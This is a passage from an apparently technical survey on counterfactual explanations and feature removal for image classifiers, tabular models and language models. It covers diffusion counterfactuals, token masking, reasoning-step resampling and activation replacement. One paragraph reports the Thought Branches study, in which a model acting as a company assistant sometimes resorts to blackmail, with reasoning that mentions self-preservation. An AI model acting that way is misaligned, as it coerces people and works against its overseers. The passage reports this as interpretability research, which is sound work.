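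Wachter and colleagues got impossible values from real data too. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, then searched for input changes that would give each student an average prediction. The data code race as 0 or 1, but with plain squared distance the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, one student's grade-point average went from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends near 4. Scaling the distance as above and keeping race at 0 or 1 removed these impossible values.

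Their method still treats the features as independent. They defend this by arguing that someone checking their file for mistakes wants to know which wrong entry could have changed the result, and a mistake can change one feature without changing the features linked to it. They also doubt that a lender could build an accurate causal model of those links and explain it to the public.

### Why the nearest image is usually noise

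The same search does badly on photographs, because a classifier can respond strongly to many tiny changes at once. Suppose a classifier computes its log-odds by adding up weighted pixel values, and each weight is 0.001 in size. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by 0.03 in whichever direction increases the log-odds, the log-odds rise by 4.5. That takes a probability from 0.10 to 0.91, though a person would hardly notice the change in the photograph. Most real classifiers are vulnerable in much the same way, even though they are not linear.

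Wachter and colleagues point out that one standard definition of an adversarial example, the smallest change to an input that alters its classification, also describes a counterfactual. Adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they conclude that coming from a "possible world" matters at least as much for a counterfactual as being close to the original.

*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) shows three ways of turning a handwritten 9 into a 7 for a small network. The nearest counterfactual is almost indistinguishable from the original 9. A method that looks for confident predictions produces something like an adversarial example. A third method, REVISE, searches using a VAE and produces a fairly convincing 7. The network gives all three images a high probability of being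 a 7, so we can't use its output to decide which image best explains the network.

### Searching among realistic images

A generator G turns a list of numbers z, called a latent code, into an image. If the search can change only z, it can reach only images that the generator can draw, and that usually rules out faint noise spread over every pixel. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, use the simplest version. They find the code that best reproduces the original image, then repeat the step

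$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\nabla_z f(G(z))$$

until the model's score reaches the target. Here ∇ is the gradient and η sets the size of the step. There is no distance penalty to tune, since the search starts at the original and stops as soon as it succeeds.

In one example, a network had misread a handwritten 6 as a 0, giving 6 a probability of only 0.15. After 1,000 search steps, the stroke at the top left had grown longer and the probability of 6 had reached 0.70. But that probability had already risen to 0.27 when the VAE reproduced the digit, before the search began. More than a fifth of the total rise therefore came from the VAE's redrawing. Anyone using this kind of method should report the score of the plain reproduction and compare the counterfactual with both that image and the original.

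Faces are harder to reproduce. With StyleGAN3, a GAN that generates detailed pictures, some reproductions altered the person's profile, eyes or hair. Goldwasser and Hooker accept that a counterfactual can only be as good as its generator. They also describe each change with scores for labelled attributes, such as lipstick or wavy hair, but these scores don't capture changes to unlabelled attributes. For example, one counterfactual for a gender classifier shortened the person's hair, but the dataset has no label for hair length.

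Diffusion models offer another route. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, add noise to the original photograph, stopping halfway to pure noise, and let a diffusion model remove it again. At each step they estimate the finished picture x̂₀, run the classifier on it, and shift the next step in the direction

$$g = 0.1\,\frac{\nabla \log p(y' \mid \hat{x}_0)}{\lVert \nabla \log p(y' \mid \hat{x}_0)\rVert} \;-\; 0.15\,\frac{\nabla d(x, \hat{x}_0)}{\lVert \nabla d(x, \hat{x}_0)\rVert}$$

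The first part moves the picture towards the target class y′ and the second keeps it close to the original. Dividing each gradient by its length lets the same two constants work for different photographs and classifiers. The diffusion model does not use class labels, so features of the target class have to come from the classifier.

### The part played by a helper classifier

Guidance alone didn't work for ordinary classifiers. When Augustin and colleagues used a Swin transformer to guide the diffusion process in turning a ladybird into a weevil, the process failed to prevent an adversarial example. The picture hardly changed, yet the transformer gave "weevil" a probability of 0.99.

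Their solution adds a second classifier, a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes. The gradients of such robust networks tend to correspond to visible features. Let v be the gradient of the classifier being explained and w the gradient of the robust one. If the angle between them is more than 30°, the method replaces w with a vector in the direction

$$u = \cos 30^\circ\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert} + \sin 30^\circ\,\frac{w_\perp}{\lVert w_\perp\rVert}$$

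where w⊥ is the part of w at right angles to v. The weights are 0.87 for the classifier being explained and 0.50 for the helper. With this correction, the ladybird became a recognisable weevil.

Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, object that a helper can obscure what the classifier has learned. They add that when the two gradients differ a lot, the result comes mainly from the robust helper. The formula always gives the larger weight to the classifier being explained, but their concern is reasonable because v by itself produced hardly any visible change. The helper may therefore contribute more to the visible weevil features than its smaller weight implies, and people will take the features they can see as the explanation.

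Comparing classifiers solves part of the problem because it can control for influences other than the classifier, which a single picture cannot do. Augustin and colleagues made counterfactuals for three ordinary classifiers with the same diffusion model and the same helper. When they turned a building into a church or a stupa, the roofs and towers tended to differ between classifiers. If the random noise is also the same, only the classifiers can account for the differences.

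Twenty people also judged the pictures. They found the changes meaningful in 62 per cent of cases and the pictures realistic in 35 per cent. However, the study explained the robust network itself, without a helper, so it doesn't show how good the pictures would be for an ordinary classifier.

### Measuring faithfulness to the model

Altmeyer and colleagues object more generally that when a VAE or another surrogate is used to make counterfactuals realistic, the realism comes from what the surrogate has learned about the data rather than from the classifier. A counterfactual may then look like a convincing 7 because the VAE has learned what 7s look like, while the classifier might have labelled almost any image a 7.

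The earlier models f = x₁ and g = x₂, whose two features are always equal in the data, show how this can happen. Starting from (0, 0), the nearest counterfactual is (1, 0) for f and (0, 1) for g. These show which feature each model uses, but neither input ever occurs. A surrogate that allows only realistic inputs returns (1, 1) for both models, so each explanation includes a change to a feature the model does not use. The dispute over marginal and conditional fills is about the same tradeoff.

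Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual *plausible* if it resembles real members of the target class, and *faithful* if it resembles what the model has learned about that class. To find out what the model has learned, they start from random inputs and repeatedly move them towards a higher score for the target class y⁺, adding some noise:

$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \frac{\epsilon_j^2}{2}\,\nabla_x \mathcal{E}_\theta(x_j \mid y^+) + \epsilon_j r_j$$

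The energy 𝓔 is the negative of the model's logit for y⁺, ε sets the step size, and r is random noise. After many steps, this gives a set of samples X̂ that the model itself associates with the class. The unfaithfulness of a counterfactual x′ is its average distance from them,

$$\mathrm{unfaith}(x') = \frac{1}{|\hat{X}|}\sum_{x\in\hat{X}} \lVert x' - x\rVert$$

and its implausibility is the same average over real examples of the class. Lower is better for both.

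Their method, ECCCo, needs no surrogate. It minimises

$$L(f(x'), y^+) + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{cost}(x') + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{E}_\theta(x' \mid y^+) + \lambda_3\,\Omega(x')$$

L is an ordinary classification loss, and the cost term keeps x′ close to the original. The energy term favours inputs that the model itself scores highly for the class. Ω penalises uncertainty through conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to find the set of labels that could reasonably apply to an input. The penalty grows when this set contains too many labels. A variant, ECCCo+, searches in a simplified space made from the directions in which the data vary most.

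The table shows results for two models on California house price data. One is a group of ordinary networks, and the other is a group of joint energy models, which learn to generate realistic inputs as well as classify them.

| Method | Unfaithfulness, ordinary | Implausibility, ordinary | Unfaithfulness, joint energy | Implausibility, joint energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
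| REVISE (VAE) | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

For the ordinary networks, ECCCo's counterfactuals are the most faithful and by far the least plausible, while REVISE's look realistic but are only slightly more faithful than the nearest counterfactual. Altmeyer and colleagues predicted this for a model that hasn't learned what the data look like. For the joint energy models, the conflict between faithfulness and plausibility nearly disappears, and REVISE is as faithful as ECCCo. The surrogate does little harm if the model has learned much the same thing.

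The gaps in faithfulness between methods are modest, about 9 per cent in the first column, and on handwritten digits they are tiny (0.243 to 0.248 for one network). Averaging distances also weakens the measure, because an input the model never generates can score the same as one it often generates. For example, if half the model's samples are at −1 and half at 1, counterfactuals at 0 and at 1 both have an average distance of 1.

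A deeper problem is that a classifier's probabilities don't fully determine its energies. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same quantity c(x) to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged but changes every energy by −c(x). Two classifiers could therefore give identical probabilities for every input and still get different faithfulness scores. Joint energy training removes much of this freedom by fitting the energies to data. Without it, the samples may partly reflect arbitrary results of training that never affect the classifier's decisions.

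### What an applicant needs

One could reply that a person refused a loan isn't studying the model. Wachter and colleagues want counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. A faithful but impossible alternative is useless for getting a better result. Using the surrogate doesn't make the advice false, because the search still checks the model's output at x′. If the applicant reaches those values and the lender hasn't changed the model, the model will approve the loan.

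This reply justifies asking for realistic alternatives, but a realistic alternative may not be achievable. In the loan example, a 33-year-old with 15 years in work is plausible, but the applicant can't become one for ten years. A realistic counterfactual may also waste the applicant's effort by including changes that the model ignores, as it did for f and g. Altmeyer and colleagues found that REVISE and ECCCo both generally produced counterfactuals farther from the original input than the nearest counterfactual, which means more work for the applicant.

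Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several alternatives, since the nearest might depend on something they can't change. They also allow linked changes, such as a new career and the income it brings. A lender could check each suggestion by undoing the changes one at a time and dropping any that aren't needed for approval, unless they would happen anyway. The surrogate causes serious trouble when a regulator or developer reads the same advice as evidence that the model is sensible, because the advice can look sensible even if the model would also approve the 23-year-old with 15 years in work.

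### Restricting the change to one region

Realistic counterfactual images also change too much at once. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* gives an example in which an earlier method turned a photograph of a jay into one of a bulbul, another kind of bird. It changed the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption, so nobody could tell which change had mattered to the model.

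The remedy is to choose a region R and let the method, RCSB, redraw only that part. The classifier steers the inpainting towards another class:

1. Choose the region. Automatically, the program computes attributions with integrated gradients, adds up their absolute values within small square cells, and keeps the highest-scoring cells. A segmentation model or a person with a brush tool can choose the region instead.
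2. Partly corrupt the region, which keeps some of its original content as a starting point.
3. Restore it step by step with a generator trained to turn masked images into complete ones. At each step, estimate the finished image, run the classifier on it, and shift the fill towards the target class.
4. Leave everything outside the region as it was.

The paper reports much more realistic images than earlier methods produced. For turning zebras into sorrel horses and back, the Fréchet Inception distance was 8.0, compared with 33.1 for the method of Augustin and colleagues. Part of this advantage comes from leaving most of each original photograph unchanged. With other settings equal, the distance rose from 9.5 to 13.0 when the region grew from 20 to 30 per cent of the image. Such figures also vary between papers. Luu and colleagues, using a different classifier, report 124.9 for Augustin and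 colleagues' method on the same pair of animals.

The share of images whose class changed is more revealing:

| How the region was chosen | Zebra and sorrel | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, 10% of the image | 94.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Outline of the animal | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Random freeform shape, 10–20% of the image | 87.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |

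Even regions matched to the photographs at random were nearly always enough to change the classifier's output. A successful change in a region is therefore poor evidence that the classifier had been relying on that region. It shows only that new content there can outweigh the rest of the picture.

Fixing the region does establish where the cause of the change lies. If only the pixels on the jay's head differ, something about the new head caused the change of class, given the rest of the photograph. The branch and the caption didn't cause the change, though they may still contribute to the prediction. In the paper's examples with hand-drawn regions, giving a cat a tiger's colouring on either its paws or its snout was enough to get "tiger", and turning one of two cucumbers into a courgette was enough to change the label for the picture.

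The new head may differ in colour, texture and shape, so it is still uncertain which feature mattered. The new content might also include a faint adversarial pattern. A useful control would be to redraw the same region without the classifier's guidance. If the class still changes, the generator is the cause.

Luu and colleagues also select the region by attribution, but they use Score-CAM, which finds the areas that most support the original class. They then search a diffusion model's latent space and discard the part of the classifier's gradient that falls outside the region. Their method needs no robust helper. Raising the region's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 concentrated the changes but lowered the success rate from 100 to 95 per cent on 100 images.

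Even without the helper, the classifier isn't the only source of class features. The diffusion model is a version of Stable Diffusion and is given a text prompt for the target class. When the method gives an Egyptian cat the long fur of a Persian, the fur may come from the prompt. Running the method with the prompt but without the classifier's gradient would show how much the prompt contributes.

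### Methods from 2026

Recent methods mostly use the classifier to update the editable region during the search. *MaskDiME* (2026) recomputes the region from the classifier's gradients as the diffusion process runs. In *FiRe*, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed region may not suit evidence that shifts as the image changes. Their method works at a single noise level and keeps earlier regions open for editing, so that partial edits aren't lost. It also gives the classifier a clean image at every step and stops as soon as the target probability is high enough. It made 1,000 small face images in just over six minutes.

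Letting the classifier determine which region is edited is convenient when nobody knows which part of the image matters. It is less useful for testing a specific hypothesis, such as whether changing a jay's head alone could change the label, because the method may edit a different part of the image.

Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, published in October, deal directly with the conflict between the generator and the classifier. At each step the generator moves the latent code in a direction v and the classifier pushes it in a direction u. If the two conflict, the method splits u into a part u∥ along v and a part u⊥ at right angles to it, and keeps

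$$\hat{u} = u_\perp + (1-\beta)\,u_\parallel, \qquad \beta = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{-\cos(u,v)}{0.5}\right)$$

If the cosine of the angle between them is −0.25, β is 0.5 and the method drops half of the opposing part. At −0.5 or below, it drops all of it. This helps keep the pictures natural, but the more the classifier's push conflicts with the generator, the less of it reaches the picture. As a result, someone looking for unusual behavior in a classifier may not see it in the pictures.

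CLEAR also pastes the original pixels back outside the final region, because passing an image through a VAE changes it slightly everywhere. On the task of adding or removing a smile, it had a Fréchet Inception distance of 2.18, against 2.51 for MaskDiME and 3.04 for RCSB. All three succeeded on at least about 99 per cent of images. The comparison covers realism, identity, sparsity and success, but includes nothing like the faithfulness measure from Altmeyer and colleagues, so we can't tell from these improvements whether the pictures describe the classifier any better.

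In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) build the classifier into the diffusion model, with a layer of human-readable concepts that guides the changes. This removes the need for a separate classifier that works on noisy images. The method suits people designing a new system, but it doesn't explain a classifier that someone else has already deployed.

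### Inferences from realistic and unrealistic counterfactuals

A realistic counterfactual shows that the model gives the target output for one plausible input. The changes, visible and invisible, were together enough to change the decision, but they may not all have been necessary. Suppose a generator turns a horse into a zebra by adding stripes and replacing a green field with dry grass, and the probability of "zebra" rises to 0.95. If the stripes alone give 0.10 and the dry grass alone gives 0.93, the classifier is responding to the grass, though a reader who saw only the finished picture would almost certainly attribute the change to the stripes.

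For the same reason, a counterfactual can show that a model depends on a feature more easily than it can rule this out. In the law school example, the search changed the race of Black students, and Wachter and colleagues take this as evidence that those students' predictions depended on race. The search didn't change the race of white students, but that doesn't show that race was irrelevant to their predictions, because changing the exam score may have been a smaller change that achieved the same result.

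An unrealistic counterfactual is as true of the model as a realistic one. If adding faint noise to a photograph changes the model's answer from ladybird to weevil, anyone who might face deliberate manipulation needs to know about that fragility. But it isn't much evidence of how the model distinguishes ladybirds from weevils in ordinary photographs, where such noise doesn't occur. In tabular data, an impossible counterfactual can be more informative. The 23-year-old with 15 years in work shows that the lender's model doesn't check years in work against age, so an applicant who exaggerated her experience could get the loan.

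## Replacing words, reasoning steps and activations in language models

A word can't be removed from a sentence by degrees, the way a photograph can be blurred. Removing it means either shortening the text or putting another token in its place. (A token is the unit a language model reads, usually a word or a piece of one.) Language models learn which words tend to go together, so they react to any unusual wording the edit creates as well as to the loss of the word. The same difficulty affects attempts to remove a step from a model's written reasoning or a component from its internal computation.

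### Ways to remove a word

| Method | Length and position | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the word | The text gets shorter and later words move forward | Sometimes broken, sometimes intact with a new meaning |
| Insert a mask, unknown-word or padding token | Unchanged if one token replaces one token | Broken, unless the model has learned to read the token as a gap |
| Insert an end-of-text token | Unchanged if one token replaces one token | Broken, and the words after it may look like the start of a new document |
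| Block attention to the word | The other words can keep their positions | Nothing fills the gap, but the model may never have met such gaps |
| Sample a replacement from a language model | Unchanged if one token replaces one token | Usually intact, but the new word has a meaning of its own |

Sridhar and colleagues point out that a model's representation of a token often depends on its position. Deleting one word can therefore change how the model represents all the words after it, by shifting their positions. Blocking attention to the word avoids this, but the block has to apply in every layer. Otherwise, the representations of later words pick up the blocked word's content in an early layer and pass it on.

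Replacing a word with a single placeholder token can change the length of the text. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, note that "Elements" is two tokens for Llama-2-7B but one for Qwen3-8B. A single placeholder would therefore shorten the text for Llama-2-7B but not for Qwen3-8B.

### A film review with one word missing

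In an invented example, a sentiment classifier gives "The film was not good" a 0.05 probability of being positive. Deleting "not" leaves "The film was good" and raises the probability to 0.95, so the word has an effect of 0.90.

Now suppose a language model proposes words for the gap in "The film was ___ good". It gives "not" a probability of 0.2, "very" 0.5 and "pretty" 0.3, and the classifier scores the three sentences 0.05, 0.97 and 0.90. The average is

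$$0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.97 + 0.3 \times 0.90 = 0.765$$

and the effect of "not" falls to 0.715.

Both numbers are correct. Deletion compares the review with one particular other review, much as a fixed baseline does. Sampling gives a conditional fill, so it measures what "not" adds to the classifier's prediction beyond what the other words already suggest. The sampled effect is smaller mainly because "not" is one of the candidates. The other two alone would average 0.944, and the effect would be 0.894.

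That share grows as a word becomes easier to guess. If the language model assigned "not" a probability of 90 per cent and divided the rest between "very" and "pretty" in the same ratio, the average would be 0.139 and the effect only 0.089, even though the classifier would depend on "not" exactly as much as before. Predictable pixels cause the same problem, and it is common in text because the surrounding words often determine small words such as "not", "of" and "to" almost completely.

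### Where the candidate words come from

Kim, Yi and colleagues proposed this kind of averaging for text in 2020 and called it *input marginalization*. They took the candidates and their probabilities from BERT, a language model trained to guess hidden words from the words on both sides, and tested the method on classifiers for sentiment and for whether one sentence follows from another. They scored each word by its weight of evidence, the difference in log-odds (base 2) that Zintgraf and colleagues had used for image patches. On this scale, "not" in the film review scores −8.5 if we delete it and −6.0 if we sample replacements. The sampled score is 30 per cent smaller in magnitude, compared with 21 per cent when we measure the change in probability.

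The models behind chatbots can't supply these probabilities directly because they read from left to right. After "The film was", such a model predicts the next word without knowing that "good" comes later. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, solve this with Bayes' rule. For each candidate w, they multiply the probability of w after the earlier words by the probability of the later words once w is in place:

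$$B(w) = \frac{p(w \mid \text{earlier})\; p(\text{later} \mid \text{earlier}, w)}{\sum_{w'} p(w' \mid \text{earlier})\; p(\text{later} \mid \text{earlier}, w')}$$

These invented figures would produce the probabilities in the film example:

| Candidate | Probability after "The film was" | Probability that "good" comes next | Product | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| very | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
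| pretty | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.3 |
| released | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Released" is a likelier continuation than "pretty" until we take account of the word "good".

The attribution for a token in the prompt is then the logarithm of a ratio,

$$A = \log \frac{p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})}{\sum_w B(w)\; p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt with } w)}$$

A is positive if the token made the response more likely than its alternatives would have, and negative if it made the response less likely. In the film example, A for "not" is ln(0.05/0.765) = −2.7 for the response "positive" and ln(0.95/0.235) = 1.4 for "negative".

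The model being explained proposes the replacements itself, so there is no mismatch between a generator and a classifier trained on different data. But a model that has learned the language poorly will propose poor replacements. The method also sums over every token in the vocabulary. Llama 3's vocabulary has more than 128,000 tokens, so explaining a 20-token prompt exactly means evaluating about 2.6 million altered prompts. Shilpika and colleagues worked with seven short prompts and eight models, the largest of which had 1.7 billion parameters. The method also needs the model's full list of token probabilities, which chatbots and many commercial interfaces don't provide.

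One of their cases shows why it helps to read the replacements. The prompt gave a short text about the Cassini space probe, labelled "Passage", and asked when the probe was launched. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct began its reply with "1997?". The model splits "Passage" into two tokens, and the second, "age", had a negative attribution. The preferred replacement was "entence", as in "Sentence". When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the reply began "The answer is 1997". They got the same reply with "Passentence", the word produced by replacing only the second token.

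The experiment confirmed that the token affected the reply. It generated a new reply, whereas the attribution only rescores the old one. It also showed that a fill can be probable under the model's distribution without being a word. Someone who saw only the attribution might have concluded that the model objected to something about age.

### Whether a mask token is neutral

Sampling takes many model runs, so most studies insert a placeholder. Qin and colleagues (2026) defend this by arguing that replacing a word with a dedicated mask token cancels its meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts", whereas grey or black pixels add information. They report no measurement with this claim. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, make the same claim in nearly the same words, but the two papers share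 most of their authors, so this is not independent support.

For BERT the claim would be plausible. Its training consisted largely of guessing words hidden behind a mask token, so it has learned to treat the token as a place where some word belongs. Models that read from left to right don't train that way, and most have no mask token. Qin and colleagues therefore had to choose a substitute for each of their 50 models:

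| Models | Token inserted for a missing word |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, InternLM2 | unknown word |
| Llama-3-8B | a reserved special token |
| Qwen2.5 and some sizes of Qwen3 | end of text, also used for padding |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B | padding for visual input |
| First-generation OLMo | padding |

Whether a replacement token is neutral depends on what the model learned about it in training. Developers set aside reserved tokens for later use, so these tokens probably appeared rarely or never in Llama 3's training text. Developers normally make a model ignore padding during training, so it has little chance to learn what padding in the middle of a sentence means. The end-of-text token does appear in training, but it marks the end of a text rather than a missing word.

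The choice could affect Qin and colleagues' results, because they measure how groups of words act together. For two words, the joint effect in log-odds is

$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first only}) - v(\text{second only}) + v(\text{neither})$$

and three of the four terms come from text with placeholders in it. Suppose the film review has log-odds of −3 for "positive". With an ideal fill, it has 3 when only "good" is visible, −1 when only "not" is visible, and 0 when neither is. The joint effect of "not" and "good" is then −3 − 3 + 1 + 0 = −5. If the placeholder lowers the log-odds of every masked version by 1, the joint effect becomes −3 − 2 + 2 − 1 = −4.

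Qin and colleagues cite a theorem that such effects, added together, always reproduce the model's output on every masked input. This holds whether or not the placeholder is neutral, so it can't show that the placeholder is neutral. In the example, the effects add up to −3 with both the ideal fill (0 − 1 + 3 − 5) and the biased one (−1 − 1 + 3 − 4). A second theorem, that only a few of the effects are large, does depend on the fill, because one of its conditions is that the model performs well on masked inputs.

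They then measured how much the joint effects changed when they made trivial changes to a prompt's format, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers". The effects were more stable in larger models. In the Qwen3 series, however, the 4-billion and 32-billion-parameter models got the end-of-text token as a placeholder, while the 8-billion and 14-billion ones got the token for visual padding. Differences within that series could therefore reflect the placeholder as well as model size. The same trend appeared in Qwen2.5, where every model got the same placeholder, so the conclusion about size doesn't rest on Qwen3 alone. The comparison of Llama-3-8B with Llama-MoE-v2, a "mixture-of-experts" model that uses only part of its network for each token, has a similar flaw because the two models got different placeholders. Llama-2-7B and Llama-MoE-v1 got the same one.

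### Placeholders in medical questions

Sridhar and colleagues measured how replacing words with a placeholder changes a language model's answers. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice questions from two medical exam collections, MedQA and MedMCQA, and replaced from 0% to 90% of the words with the string UNKWORDS. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare how often the model chose each answer before and after the replacement.

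Their most telling result comes from a language model they retrained on questions in which each word had a 50 per cent chance of being replaced with the placeholder. Its divergence was still 0.170 on MedQA and 0.152 on MedMCQA, compared with at most 0.027 for their retrained image and tabular models. Suppose a model picks each of four options equally often on complete questions. Its divergence would be 0.170 if one option's share rose from 25 to 52 per cent and the other three split the rest equally.

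This is evidence against assuming that a placeholder is harmless, but it doesn't directly refute Qin and colleagues, because UNKWORDS is an invented string and not a dedicated token. The model probably splits it into several pieces, so each replacement may also lengthen the question. Some of the shift may not be an artefact, since a question with most of its words missing may be unanswerable, and a model that has to guess can reasonably favour one letter. A direct test would put the unknown-word, padding and end-of-text tokens in the same places in the same questions and compare the answers.

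Hase, Xie and Bansal had already proposed in 2021 that a text classifier be trained on sentences with words missing, using the same kind of removal as the explanation. They argued that without this training, the classifier's output on such sentences partly reflects accidents such as its random starting weights, because ordinary training doesn't determine what that output should be. The medical results suggest that this approach can be harder for a large language model than for an image classifier, although a different training schedule might have worked better.

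Sridhar and colleagues also tried MCal, their correction for a model's outputs, on the commercial model GPT-4o-mini. They used LIME to explain its answers to selected questions, including one where it had to choose between four drugs. After the correction, "hematuria" (blood in the urine) and "pain" became more important to the answer, and "suprapubic", which only gives the location of the pain, became less important. This makes medical sense, since hematuria is a well-known side effect of one of the drugs, but they say experts would need to check the result.

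### Replacing whole sentences

Researchers often remove one sentence at a time from long prompts. Walker and Ewetz (2025) compare two ways of doing this in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. The first replaces the sentence's tokens with end-of-sequence tokens and measures how far the probability of the model's original output falls. The second is ReAGent, which Zhao and Shan introduced in 2024 to avoid off-distribution inputs. ReAGent takes its replacements from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, but for larger gaps Walker and Ewetz used Longformer, which can read longer texts.

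They tested both on school maths problems with the sentence "Unrelated sentence." inserted several times. A good explanation should divide the credit fairly evenly among the original sentences. Their score is the fraction of original sentences that get between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. For a problem with three original sentences, that range is from a sixth to a half of the credit. The last two columns give the scores for a method that traces credit through the model's reasoning.

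| Model | End-of-sequence tokens | ReAGent | End-of-sequence tokens, traced | ReAGent, traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.237 | 0.252 | 0.420 | 0.437 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.262 | 0.309 | 0.437 | 0.472 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 0.191 | 0.196 | 0.442 | 0.458 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 0.230 | 0.250 | 0.425 | 0.436 |

ReAGent scores higher in every row, but by at most 0.05. Scores varied so much between problems (the standard deviation was between 0.23 and 0.31) that most of these differences could be due to chance, even with 500 problems. In deletion tests the two fills also scored about the same, although those tests used end-of-sequence tokens, which may have favoured the simpler method. Realistic sentences brought little benefit here. Tracing credit through the reasoning raised the score by 0.16 to 0.26, several times as much as changing the fill.

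### Keeping the reasoning fixed

Tracing helps because the model can still use text derived from a sentence after that sentence is removed. Suppose a prompt says that Tom has three boxes of four apples, and the model writes "3 × 4 = 12" before giving its answer. If we blank out the sentence about the boxes but keep the working, the model can still copy 12 from the working. The sentence then seems unimportant, even though the model needed it to write the working.

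Walker and Ewetz call their solution CAGE. They measure how much each generated sentence depends on everything before it, including the model's earlier sentences, set negative values to zero, and scale the rest to add up to 1. They then pass the credit backwards. If A is the table of these direct influences and I the identity matrix, the total influences are

$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

Suppose 0.9 of the credit for the working goes to the sentence about the boxes and 0.1 to the question. For the answer, 0.8 of the credit goes to the working and 0.1 each to the sentence and the question. Counting only direct credit for the answer, the sentence and the question look equally important. When the working's credit is passed back to them, the sentence gets 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82 and the question gets 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18.

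CAGE assumes that influence multiplies along a chain, which may not hold in a real model. Walker and Ewetz present CAGE as a simplified picture of how influence spreads, not a description of the model's internal computation. CAGE also discards negative influence, so its explanations don't show when a sentence counted against the final answer. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping the negative values made the explanations worse.

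### Editing a step or sampling another

An investigator can instead change a reasoning step and let the model rewrite everything after it. Writing the new step by hand, for example by changing "3 × 4 = 12" to "3 × 4 = 14", tests a precise hypothesis, such as whether the model will detect an error. But the edited step is off-distribution, like a grey square covering part of an image. The model would hardly ever have written that line itself, so its reaction may reveal little about how it normally reasons.

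Resampling avoids this by returning to the point just before the step and letting the model continue from there many times. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues did this in *Thought Anchors* (2025) with reasoning models working on competition maths problems. For each sentence of a solution, they generated 100 new continuations, each running to a final answer. They used a similarity measure to select the continuations whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original, then compared their final answers with those the model reached when it kept the sentence.

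In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and each of the other four digits takes four binary digits. The model was on course to answer 20, which counts four binary digits for all five 6s, until it wrote a sentence proposing to convert the number to decimal as well. Resampling showed that this sentence was a turning point, although it contains no calculation. Across the problems, sentences in which the model planned or doubted its earlier work tended to have more effect than sentences in which it calculated.

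Resampling measures whether the model's reasoning path depended on writing a sentence at that point. If the model leaves out a routine calculation, it will usually do the calculation a sentence or two later, and the final answer won't change. The answer may still depend on the content of that calculation, which resampling doesn't measure.

Discarding the resampled sentences that repeat the original also changes the result, as dropping "not" from the candidates did in the film review. Suppose the model is right 80 per cent of the time after a certain step. When we resample the step 100 times, the model writes much the same thing in 60 cases and is still right 80 per cent of the time. In the other 40, it is right 30 per cent of the time. The average over all 100 is 60 per cent, so the effect is 20 points. Counting only the 40 gives an effect of 50 points. The 20-point figure uses the conditional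 average, while the 50-point figure describes what happens when the model takes a different route. Researchers should state which figure they are reporting and how many continuations they used, since a proportion based on 40 runs has a typical error of about 7 points.

In a follow-up, *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues directly compared resampling with inserting text. In decision-making tasks, inserting text that the model had not produced had small and unstable effects, while choosing resampled sentences with the desired content had larger effects. They also studied scenarios in which a model, acting as an assistant in a company, may resort to blackmail. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned self-preservation, which a reader could easily have taken for the motive, but resampling those sentences made little difference to whether it blackmailed anyone.

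They resampled again whenever the removed idea came back later in the text. Some planning statements returned many times, and had a large effect once they were kept out for good. However, the number of continuations grows quickly. Generating 100 for each sentence of a 150-sentence solution requires 15,000, even without the repeated resampling.

### Replacing internal activations

Researchers face the same choice inside the network. To find out what a component does, they replace its activations (the numbers it passes on) with zero, with their average over many inputs, or with the values the component produced for another input. Suppose one component always outputs a value near 10, which later layers rely on as a constant, while another outputs 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones. Replacing each output with zero changes the first by about 10 and the second by only 1, so the first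 component looks more important. Replacing each with its average barely changes the first but still removes the second's information about whether the subject is singular or plural. Averages are therefore useful for studying how the model tells inputs apart, but an average may be a value the component never produces. Values from another input avoid this problem, but the result then depends on which input we choose.

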